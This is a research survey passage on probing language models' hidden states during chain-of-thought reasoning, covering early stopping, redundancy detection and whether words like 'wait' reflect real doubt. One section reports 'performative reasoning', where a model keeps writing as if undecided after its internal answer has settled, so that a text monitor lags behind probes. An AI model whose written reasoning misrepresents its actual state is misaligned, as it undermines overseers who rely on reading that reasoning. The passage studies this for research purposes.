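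These methods use the norm as a measure of reasoning activity, but they do not distinguish useful activity from waste. The score for choosing a response is the sum of the norms of all its tokens, so a long response tends to be chosen even if half of it is repetition. Tokens with high norms in late layers include "if" and "but", which are as ambiguous as "wait". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the norm also varies with the difficulty and subject of the task.

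### Decorative and load-bearing steps

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether a model's answer depends on the content of its written steps. The researchers took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it explicitly, and otherwise ended with a wrong answer. A step was load-bearing if the error changed the answer. If the model ignored the error, the step's text may have been decorative, but the model may instead have recalculated the value from the question.

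The injected error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning tasks). The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found a rate of 24% on that benchmark, compared with the study's own 44% for the same sample, but this was still above the 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. When the researchers changed only numbers or operators, the rate on multistep arithmetic was 64.5%, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. A 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the errors less often, in 16.8% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard.

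These results suggest that a step's text matters more when the problem is hard for the model. However, they concern inserted errors, and the original step might still have been useful even if the model could recover from a corrupted one.

The researchers could not distinguish ignored errors from those that changed the answer with the logit lens, so they trained probes on the hidden states from before, at and after the altered step. They joined these states and reduced the resulting 10,752 numbers to 128 principal components, which kept only 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. A linear probe trained on the components identified ignored errors with an AUROC of 0.85 and 79.4% accuracy, compared with about 67% accuracy from always guessing "ignored".

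The probes used labels and 128 inputs, whereas the lens comparison used a single score, so some advantage was to be expected. Part of the advantage may also come from recognising which dataset a question came from. Gemma ignored the error in 94.5% of GSM8K continuations and 41.5% of MMLU continuations. If the probe's sample mixed the two datasets and had the same rates, a rule based only on the dataset would be about 76% accurate. In a sample that matched the overall mix of outcomes, the probes still beat always guessing the most common outcome by at least 13 points, so recognising the dataset probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

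The labels also made the probe look more successful than it was. With early labels based on keywords such as "wait" and "actually", it distinguished the three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy. After a language model relabelled the examples, accuracy on the same features fell to 75.0%. The original labels had depended partly on the type of inserted error, which the probe had learned to recognise. Even the improved labels are uncertain. Among continuations that ended correctly, rewording the labelling model's instructions changed the share of ignored errors from 4.0% to 89.2%. Against human labels, the probe for ignored errors scored 66.7%, only six points better than always giving the same answer.

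To test whether the signal also controls the outcome, the researchers added the direction of a linear probe for errors that change the answer to the hidden states at layer 21 while the model continued. Without this change, 93.9% of the examples in that category ended in a wrong answer. At the largest positive strength, 90.9% did, compared with 89.4% for a random direction of the same length. Adding the probe direction at other layers and strengths made no clear difference either.

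Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 such examples. The failure of the single direction shows that a direction can predict what a model will do without being an effective way to change it. The probe may still detect something relevant to the model's behaviour. The largest push had a length of 10, which may be small compared with the hidden states, and the relevant information may be spread over several directions.

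## Trained probes: telling redundant from productive reasoning

Unlike principal component analysis, a probe learns from labels. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model's current answer is correct, whether that answer is final, whether a correct solution has already appeared, and whether the trace will finish.

A probe's training target affects when it stops the model. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer halfway through a trace and never revises it. A probe trained to predict whether the current answer is the model's final one should stop it there, which saves tokens and leaves accuracy unchanged, while a probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct should let it continue to the end.

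### Whether the current answer is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning are correct. They split each reasoning trace into pieces, starting a new one at any paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each piece and compare it with the correct one, and merged pieces without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear probe did well enough for many combinations of model and dataset.

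The team tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. For the 8B model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. For the 32B distilled model, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also checked calibration, which is whether the scores can serve as probabilities. About 80% of the answers that score 0.8, for example, should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. The paper describes the errors as below 0.1, but that is true of 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the largest error is 0.14.

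Probes for the 8B model transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets. Training on GSM8K gave an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, and training on MATH gave 0.83 on GSM8K. On the logic questions, the AUROC of these probes fell to 0.56 and 0.63. Calibration transferred poorly to AIME, where calibration error rose from 0.10 to between 0.25 and 0.31. One reason may be that the model answered more than 70% of GSM8K and MATH problems correctly, compared with 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on the easier sets would predict too many correct answers. But the largest error came from the probe trained on KnowLogic, where only 44% of answers were correct, so the difference in accuracy can't be the whole explanation. A stopping threshold chosen on one set of problems may therefore carry a different risk on another.

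The researchers also trained a probe on states from the middle of a piece and report that it could predict whether the coming answer would be correct. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at its peak. But about 77% of this model's MATH answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its peak. AUROC, which this imbalance doesn't inflate, also rose towards the end of the piece. The test traces contain about seven answers each, so some 85% of the pieces come after an earlier answer, and the probe may be judging that answer instead of predicting the next one.

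To estimate savings, Zhang and colleagues went through the 8B model's finished MATH traces and took the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens with an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens. Gemini identified the answers with the whole trace available, so a live system would save less if it needed time to recognise that the model had just given an answer.

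Problem difficulty could explain much of the AUROC. Answers to the same problem usually share a label, so a probe that only detected easy problems would score well without assessing individual answers. Such a probe would do worse at choosing where to stop within a trace. But it would still beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers, because it would stop early only on easy problems, so the advantage over that rule doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation.

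### Attention probes and final answers

A probe that reads a single token's hidden state can miss something the model established earlier. Suppose a model writes "so *x* = 12" and then "Let me put that back into the equation." The hidden state after "12" may clearly indicate that the model has an answer, but a sentence later it may mostly concern the substitution. The probe could then switch from "answer found" to "no answer" although the answer hasn't changed.

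An attention probe avoids this by pooling several states and learning which of them to weight most. Scalena and colleagues use one to detect the commitment boundary, a design they took from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), where similar probes predict which option a model will choose. At the end of sentence *i*, their probe computes

α(*j*) = exp(*u* · *h*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*u* · *h*(*k*))

*c*(*i*) = Σ α(*j*) *V* *h*(*j*)

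Here *h*(*j*) is the normalised hidden state at the last token of sentence *j*, and both sums cover only the last *w* sentences. The learned vector *u* determines how much weight each sentence gets, and the learned matrix *V* extracts the useful content. The probe joins *c*(*i*) to a transformed copy of the current sentence's state, replaces negative entries with zero, and converts the result into probabilities for the forced-answering labels "no-guess", "mid-guess" and "final-guess".

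For example, suppose *V* extracts one number, the evidence for a settled answer. Suppose this number is 1.0, 0.1 and 0 for the last three sentences, and *u* · *h*(*j*) is 2, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the pooled evidence is 0.80. A plain average would give 0.37, and the latest sentence alone would give 0.

Scalena and colleagues found that averaging the states of all tokens in the window was always worse than using the last token's state. They don't compare the attention probe with one that reads only the current sentence, so the attention probe's advantage on this task is plausible but unmeasured. They also describe the answer stages as linearly decodable, although their probe replaces negative entries with zero, which makes it nonlinear.

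The probes were trained on half of the MATH-500 problems and tested on other MATH-500 problems and on AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. A probe "fires" when it predicts "final-guess" for two sentences in a row.

| Model and test set | Detected | Fired too early | Median delay (share of trace) | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
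| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 30% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B, other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The paper defines detection as firing within two sentences after the boundary. But gemma's probe has a detection rate of 98–99% on the other sets with a median delay of at least a quarter of the trace, which fits that definition only if most traces have about eight sentences or fewer. The rate probably counts any firing after the boundary, however late. A probe that fired only at the end of every trace would then score 100%, so the early-firing rate and the delay are more informative.

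Gemma's MATH-500 result is also doubtful. The main results give 62% detection, 16% early firing and 25% misses for the model's best probe, which add up to more than 100%. An appendix gives 95%, 5% and 0%, which fit better with Gemma's high rates on the other sets.

Scalena and colleagues measured how early stopping affects accuracy by cutting finished gpt-oss traces where the probe fired and forcing an answer. On MATH-500, where full accuracy was about 80%, stopping at the first "final-guess" prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of full accuracy, a loss of roughly 9 points. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%, a loss of roughly 2 points. Without retraining, the probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 6% on ZebraLogic. The largest loss was on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

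At every setting, the probe did better than cutting traces at a fixed share of their length. This baseline is demanding in one respect, because it uses a trace's total length, which a real system wouldn't know in advance. A text-only rule, such as stopping when the same answer has appeared twice, would be a better test of whether the hidden states matter.

### Whether a correct solution has already appeared

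Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, trained a probe directly on the point where reasoning becomes redundant. They used GPT-4o to divide traces on MATH500 problems into solution attempts and judge each attempt's answer. They labeled everything up to the end of the first correct attempt as productive and everything after it as redundant. In 279 of 284 traces, the answer also stops changing at that point, so a probe for correct solutions and a probe for final answers would learn almost the same label on this dataset.

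QwQ-32B wrote the traces, and the team passed them through Qwen3-8B to collect its hidden states at layer 32. From 61 traces, they took the last 20 tokens before the boundary and the first 20 after it. A linear probe sorted these tokens with 85.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.928 on traces it hadn't seen. The team then tested whether something simpler could explain the result:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
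|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position in the trace and trace length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states after removing what position predicts | 86.4% |
| Hidden states at matched positions | 86.1% |
| Hidden states with boundaries swapped between traces | 48.5% |
| Single words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states after removing what the words predict | 84.6% |

Position was unlikely to explain the result, because tokens 20 places before and after a boundary are at nearly the same point in a long trace. The comparison with the word classifier is more informative but uneven, because a hidden state can contain information from all the text so far, including an answer stated several sentences earlier, while the word classifier uses only the tokens near the boundary.

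The probe may also just detect that an attempt has ended. The tokens before the boundary usually state an answer, and those after it begin a check or another method, whether or not the answer is right. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the 20 tokens after correct attempts with the 20 tokens after wrong ones. The original probe's redundancy scores averaged 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.96). A new probe trained to separate the two kinds of ending reached 0.87 over 725 endings, compared with 0.54 for a word classifier.

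These results are the best evidence in the study that the hidden states contain information beyond the nearby wording, but only 29 of the 725 endings were wrong. At least 412 of the 696 correct endings followed an attempt that repeated an earlier success, since each of the 284 traces can have only one first correct attempt. The probe could be detecting that the model has reached the same answer again, which a program could also detect by comparing answers in the text.

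Wrong attempts are also more common on hard problems. To control for this, the team looked at 11 traces in which the model failed before it succeeded, and the AUROC was still 0.85, with a lower bound of 0.71. In these traces, however, at least one wrong ending comes before the first correct one, so a probe that distinguished early attempts from late ones would also do well. The position controls near the boundary don't rule this out, and 11 traces are too few to separate correctness from order with much confidence.

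The result shows that Qwen3-8B's states reflect whether a solution written by another model is correct. The signal could be weaker when a model reads its own trace, because it may make the same mistakes when judging a solution as it made when writing it.

### The first-attempt shortcut

A detector trained on these traces could learn to always flag the second attempt as redundant. In 273 of the 284 traces, the first attempt was correct, so redundancy began with the second. This rule would match nearly all the labels, but when the first attempt was wrong, it would stop the model just as it began to correct the mistake.

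To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added traces in which a wrong attempt comes before a correct one. If the original first attempt was wrong, they reused it. Otherwise, GPT-4o rewrote it as a plausible solution with a different answer. A trace with a wrong attempt followed by one correct attempt counts as productive throughout. If there are several correct attempts, everything after the first correct one counts as redundant. These traces, together with reordered sets of correct attempts, increased the training set from 568 examples to 1,533.

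The full detector uses attention to pool the hidden states of the question and the trace so far, then updates a memory at every token. After the team removed the effect of position, the scores of the detector trained on the original data still distinguished later attempts from first attempts with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the new traces to the training data lowered this to 0.53, close to chance. On 15 natural traces where the model corrected itself, the original detector fired before the end of the first correct solution in ten, and the improved one in two. On 130 traces without self-correction, the two versions fired this early in 13 and 14 cases.

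When the team moved an attempt to construct a trace, they replaced its first sentence with a stock phrase, and a correct attempt after a wrong one always began with a self-check such as "Wait, let me check if there are any mistakes." The detector might have learned to treat such phrases as productive. The improvement on natural traces, where no phrases were inserted, suggests that it learned more than this, although that result depends on 15 examples.

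The detector's memory was essential. Replacing it with a linear classifier on the same attention-pooled features reduced accuracy on the training tokens from 96.1% to 62.5%. A simple probe worked near the boundary where the text changes from stating an answer to rechecking it. Attention pooling alone was not enough hundreds of tokens later, when a line of algebra in a redundant check may look much like one in a first solution and the detector has to retain the information that a correct solution came earlier.

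Wang and colleagues left out 10 traces that contained no correct attempt. The detector therefore had no examples of a model that keeps failing, the case where stopping would save the most tokens and reduce accuracy the least.

### Whether the trace will finish

To catch such failures early, Oladri and colleagues trained a probe for non-convergence on the second run of their 200 AIME problems, in which 76 traces did not finish. The probe outperformed surface features at eight of the nine positions tested, but its average lead was small and not statistically significant. The lead was largest after 50 tokens, where a linear probe on layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for the surface features.

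The team replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which raises both scores. They tested each probe on five groups of about 40 traces. A detector with no predictive power would score about 0.53 on average if they averaged the five AUROCs before applying this rule, and about 0.58 if they applied it to each group separately. The surface features may therefore have had no predictive power at token 50, and the hidden states only a little.

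The probe's signal didn't grow between token 50 and token 300. Oladri and colleagues think this supports early stopping, since waiting brings no benefit. It also suggests that the probe isn't detecting anything that develops in the reasoning. After 50 tokens a model has often done little more than restate the problem, so the probe may be estimating the problem's difficulty.

Their data support this explanation. A problem's number in the exam correlates modestly with non-convergence (0.43), which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the risk rises steadily with the number. The problem's number alone would then predict non-convergence much better than the probe does.

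Across all 28 layers at token 150, the best result was at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.608. Because this is the highest of many noisy estimates, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five test groups, we can't conclude that layer 20 is better than the others. The study shows at most a weak early warning signal in one small model.

### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether a model's hidden states predict the length of a reasoning trace before it begins. They recorded the hidden state at the opening thinking marker for problems from MATH and trained a linear probe to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. On held-out problems, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 for several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B. Later layers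 gave better predictions.

They conclude that the models plan their reasoning length in advance, but the correlation could arise without a plan. Hard problems lead to longer traces, so a state that represented only the question's difficulty would also predict length. Comparing the probe with the dataset's difficulty labels, or with a text classifier given only the question, would show how much the probe adds.

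Sheng and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls length. MATH has five difficulty levels. For each level *i* from 2 to 5, they subtracted the average state for level 1 from the average state for level *i*. The four differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 at the best layer, and they grew longer with difficulty. The team averaged them into a vector *r* and steered the model by adding a multiple of it to the hidden states:

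*h*′ = *h* + λ*r*

Negative values of λ shortened the reasoning and positive values lengthened it, while the length of the answer after the closing marker stayed about the same. Steering also changed the score the model gives the closing marker, which is one way it affects reasoning length. These results are causal evidence that the direction influences how long a model reasons, but they don't show that the model plans a particular length, because making it treat a question as harder could also lengthen its reasoning.

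Shorter reasoning usually came with lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues, however, had cut tokens with little or no loss of accuracy at moderate strength. Their direction came from differences in length and hesitation instead of difficulty levels, so it may remove more hesitation and less of the useful work. The two studies also used different strengths and problems, so comparing them directly is unreliable.

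Moderate steering towards longer reasoning raised accuracy in all five models that Sheng and colleagues report on. The gains were 0.1 to 0.6 points on MATH500 and 1.3 to 5.8 points on AIME 2024. Choosing the best of several steering strengths on the same problems could produce small gains by chance, especially on a set as small as AIME.

The team suggests using the length predictor to detect overthinking. A long predicted trace for a question that should need little reasoning would be a warning sign. However, the predicted length doesn't show which part of the trace is redundant. If a model habitually checks every answer three times, a probe trained on its traces will include those checks in the expected length, so a wasteful trace will look normal.

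### Predicting success from the first words

A probe may be able to predict whether a model will succeed before the model starts to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) cites two studies that report such predictions, Afzal and colleagues (2025) and David (2025). Kirin's own results show that the difficulty of the question can easily account for these predictions. Adding the model's state at the end of the prompt to a few simple facts about the question raised the AUROC only from 0.681 to 0.709. The first words of reasoning were more informative.

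The model in this study, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Each pass produces another set of hidden states to read. Kirin's main task was a set of artificial logic problems, each with facts, rules and a statement that is true, false or unknown.

An earlier version of the study read the hidden states just before the line with the final answer. But in 56% of the responses on one set, the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore repeated the test after 48 generated tokens and excluded responses that had already given an answer.

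On this test, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. A baseline that used only the length of the prompt and the number of proof steps, without any reasoning text, reached 0.686. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641, and DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.770. But when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777.

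Kirin then ran a second test on 1,164 harder problems, with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline using token confidence and six facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681, the hidden states alone had 0.683, and the two combined had 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the apparent predictive ability in the first test could therefore have come from recognising difficult questions.

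Comparing two responses to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In 73 pairs with one correct and one wrong response, the probe gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%). Confidence and question features reached only 52%. The first 48 tokens therefore contain some information about whether a particular response will be correct. But the word-frequency classifier reached 75% on the same pairs, so this information is also available in the visible words.

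In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response was the first to commit to an answer, and 52% otherwise. It may have been detecting signs that the model was about to answer too soon. Such signs can help a stopping rule identify traces that should continue, but detecting them is a narrower ability than judging whether the reasoning is sound.

The result has not replicated elsewhere so far. On GSM8K, the probe scored the correct response higher in 53% of pairs, and on a closely related model, in 57%. Both intervals include chance. The related model often began by making up extra answer options, so its first tokens contained little reasoning for the probe to use.

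### Beyond text, position and difficulty

The next table compares these signals with the three simpler explanations. "Open" means that the comparisons described above don't settle the question.

| Predicted from hidden states | Better than text? | Better than position? | Better than difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer is correct | Open | Better than stopping after a fixed number of answers | Open |
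| Current answer is final | Open | Better than cutting at a fixed share of the trace | Probably, since difficulty alone can't locate a sentence within a trace |
| Correct solution has appeared | Better than nearby words | Yes near the boundary; open for correct against wrong endings | Probably, based on 11 traces |
| Trace will not finish | Not significantly | Yes, since all traces are read at the same position | No, the exam's problem number is probably better |
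| Answer will be correct, after 48 tokens | About equal to the best text reader | Yes, since all responses are read at the same position | Yes within questions, but only on one task and one model |
| Length of the trace | Open | Not applicable | Open |

The evidence is strongest for probes that detect that the model has reached its answer or a correct solution. These probes identify a point within a trace, which can't be done from the problem's difficulty alone, and they outperform simple position rules. The evidence that probes can predict failure from the first few dozen tokens of a trace is much weaker.

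None of these probes has a clear and repeatable advantage over a capable model that reads the full text. Subhnil and colleagues found a similar limit for predicting final correctness. A large advantage may be impossible in principle, because a model computes its hidden states entirely from the text it has read and written, so a second model running the same computation on that text would recover the same states. The practical advantage of a probe is that it takes less compute than a separate text model such as DeBERTa, which has to process the text again.

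## Verbal signals compared with internal belief

In the 2 + 3 trace, DeepSeek-R1 stops solving and starts rechecking at the word "Wait". Many traces follow the same pattern, so "wait", "hmm" and "let me check" are plausible signs of overthinking. If they were reliable, a program could find wasted reasoning by searching the text for them, without access to hidden states. Researchers have tested this by comparing these phrases with the model's belief, which here means only the probability of each answer at a given point, as estimated by a probe or forced answering.

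### Marker lists and how researchers count them

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Let LLMs Break Free from Overthinking via Self-Braking Tuning*, built a marker list while preparing data to train models that stop earlier. They went through DeepSeek-R1's traces and collected words that signal reconsideration, checking or a new approach. Cues such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "However" often introduce a second or third solution attempt. Their marker ratio κ is the share of a trace's tokens that are on the list. They combine it with η, the position of the first correct step as a share of all steps:

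overthink score = 0.1κ + 0.9(1 − η)

Suppose a trace reaches the correct answer at step 15 of 20, and 3% of its tokens are markers. The steps after the answer add 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to the score and the markers add 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, for a total of 0.228. One version of the method cuts a training trace once the score passes 0.2, and in this example it would cut at the same step without the markers. Zhao and colleagues gave the marker ratio a low weight because word frequencies vary with the prompt, the source of the text and the model's style, so in practice the ratio has almost no influence on the score.

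Some training data includes sentences that teach the model to stop, such as "Wait, I've gotten the same answer multiple times, time to end the thinking." A model trained on this sentence may write "Wait" where its reasoning ends, so the word can mean different things depending on how a model was trained.

Other researchers measure markers differently. Scalena and colleagues count a sentence only if a marker is among its first three words, because a word like "actually" in the middle of a sentence may not signal a second thought. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measure the probability the model assigns to each word immediately after a paragraph break. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, had another language model label turning points and told it to flag only genuine changes of course, which should exclude a "hmm" that isn't followed by one.

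### How far the text trails the internal answer

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and from GPQA-Diamond. All of them have four options. At each point in a trace, three methods predicted which option the model would finally choose:

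- An attention probe, which pools hidden states from across the text so far, gave a probability for each option.
- Forced answering closed the thinking block and read the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe on a single token, which is slightly better than chance.

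On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. Larger numbers mean a larger difference in slope:

| Model and question set | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
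|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The MMLU pattern has been called performative reasoning, because the model goes on writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, R1 is asked what "New World Order" meant, and the probe gives option B more than 90% probability before R1 has written any reasoning. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence doesn't change.

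However, the measure can miss a constant lag. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 35% to 90%, the slopes differ by 0.45. If the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and the monitor's from 30% to 60%, the difference is zero, although the monitor is 30 points behind throughout. R1's value of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the two methods improved at nearly the same rate, but only the accuracy curves show how far apart they were. The contrast between question sets is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA-Diamond value is about half its MMLU value.

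Some of the lag arises because the monitor is instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, so a capable model that answered the question itself would often name R1's final choice without seeing its reasoning. The probes do better than chance while R1 is still reading the question. The MMLU result shows that the reasoning had not yet stated the answer, but not that only hidden states could reveal it.

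Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on random labels as a control, and it performed at chance. They take this as evidence that the ordinary probe reads out an existing answer instead of computing it. But a probe trained on random labels has nothing useful to learn, so it would fail however much computation it could do. The linear probe failed, so it is also unclear how much the attention probe computes the answer itself by combining information from different tokens.

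Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory. In the models distilled from R1, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, probes on MMLU were less accurate early in the trace than in R1, and probe accuracy for the smallest model started near chance. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the trace.

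### Stopping when the probe is confident

The system can use the same probe to end the reasoning early and return an option once the probe's confidence in that option passes a threshold. For R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97%.

The paper's abstract gives different token savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't give the thresholds. A lower threshold saves more tokens, so these figures may come from other points on the same curves. The figures with thresholds are more useful because a reader can see how much accuracy was lost for each saving.

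A system that returns the probe's own choice works only for questions with a fixed set of options. On MMLU, it should also have to outperform answering without reasoning, because the model was already accurate when forced to answer at the start. GPT-OSS's probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

In another of the paper's examples, the probe became confident too early. R1 had to say what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which follows Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1 turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence could have left R1 with the answer it later abandoned.

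### Turning points in confident and unconfident traces

If turning points were only a habit of style, they should be equally common whether or not the model's belief is steady. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU. They used Gemini to label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then picked out the traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident in its final answer throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

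| Model | Turning points per 100 steps, steady high confidence | Turning points per 100 steps, all other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Turning points were about twice as common in the less confident traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points are genuine when they appear. But R1 wrote two turning points per 100 steps in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and these are false signs of doubt by the study's own standard.

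The published rates don't support the abstract's stronger claim that turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Over all traces, R1 had 3.8 turning points per 100 steps and GPT-OSS had 8.9. These averages imply that the steady traces contain about 15% of R1's turning points and 10% of GPT-OSS's. But the steady traces also contain only about 28% and 16% of the steps, which explains part of the imbalance. The researchers also didn't select the other traces for large shifts, so a trace that stayed at 85% throughout would be among them.

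Question difficulty could also explain the difference. A hard question lowers the probe's confidence and gives the model more mistakes to correct, so traces with lower confidence would also contain more turning points, even if no individual turning point reflected a change of belief.

A stricter test is whether verbal turning points and shifts in internal belief happen at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps of it. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and turning points did little to predict later shifts on either dataset. For GPT-OSS, the order seemed to reverse in some comparisons. The results also changed considerably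 with the window size and threshold, and the researchers concluded that there is no consistent local relationship.

Even the one clear result, the doubling, may simply reflect a difference between traces. Stretches that follow a shift come only from traces that contain one, and those traces have more turning points anyway. Comparing stretches within the same trace would remove this problem.

### Markers before and after the answer settles

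Scalena and colleagues counted markers within traces before and after the commitment boundary, the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. They tested three models on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides, at similar rates. In Qwen3-14B, for example, roughly 12% of sentences on each side began with "but". "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in gemma and gpt-oss, but not in Qwen3-14B. No marker shifted in the same direction in all three models.

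This is compatible with the finding that turning points accompany low confidence. Suppose a model opens two sentences in 100 with a marker on easy questions and five in 100 on hard ones, and the rate stays constant throughout each trace. Marker rates would then differ greatly between confident and unconfident traces, but not between positions within a trace. An observer could use the markers to guess that a question was hard for the model, but not to tell whether its answer had settled.

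The two studies also differ in what they counted. Scalena and colleagues counted even an idle "But let me verify" as a marker, while Boppana and colleagues counted only real changes of course. Real changes might well become rarer after the boundary even if the verbal markers don't. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model was right without reasoning, which probably removed most cases of steady high confidence. This exclusion may also explain why they found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task, while Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. Neither study made both comparisons on the same traces.

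Frequent markers after the boundary don't prove that the later checks aren't real. Scalena and colleagues locate the boundary using the finished trace. If a check had overturned the answer and led to a new one, the largest rise towards the final answer would probably have come later, putting that check before the boundary. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that confirmed the answer. A model that really tested its result, and would have changed it if it had found an error, would produce the same pattern.

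### Two roles of "wait"

Hwang and colleagues classified uses of "wait" by when they occur. They cut traces at many points, forced the model to answer and recorded the probability it gave the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits, which avoids the ambiguity of reading only the first token. If the answer is 204, and the model gives 90% to the 2, then 80% to the 0 and 95% to the 4, the answer's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68%.

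The probability usually rose suddenly. The researchers placed the jump at the point where the average of the next four readings most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. Typical rethinks are "Wait, but in this case" and "Wait, but actually", which extend or redirect the reasoning. A typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check", which comes after the model has reached its solution.

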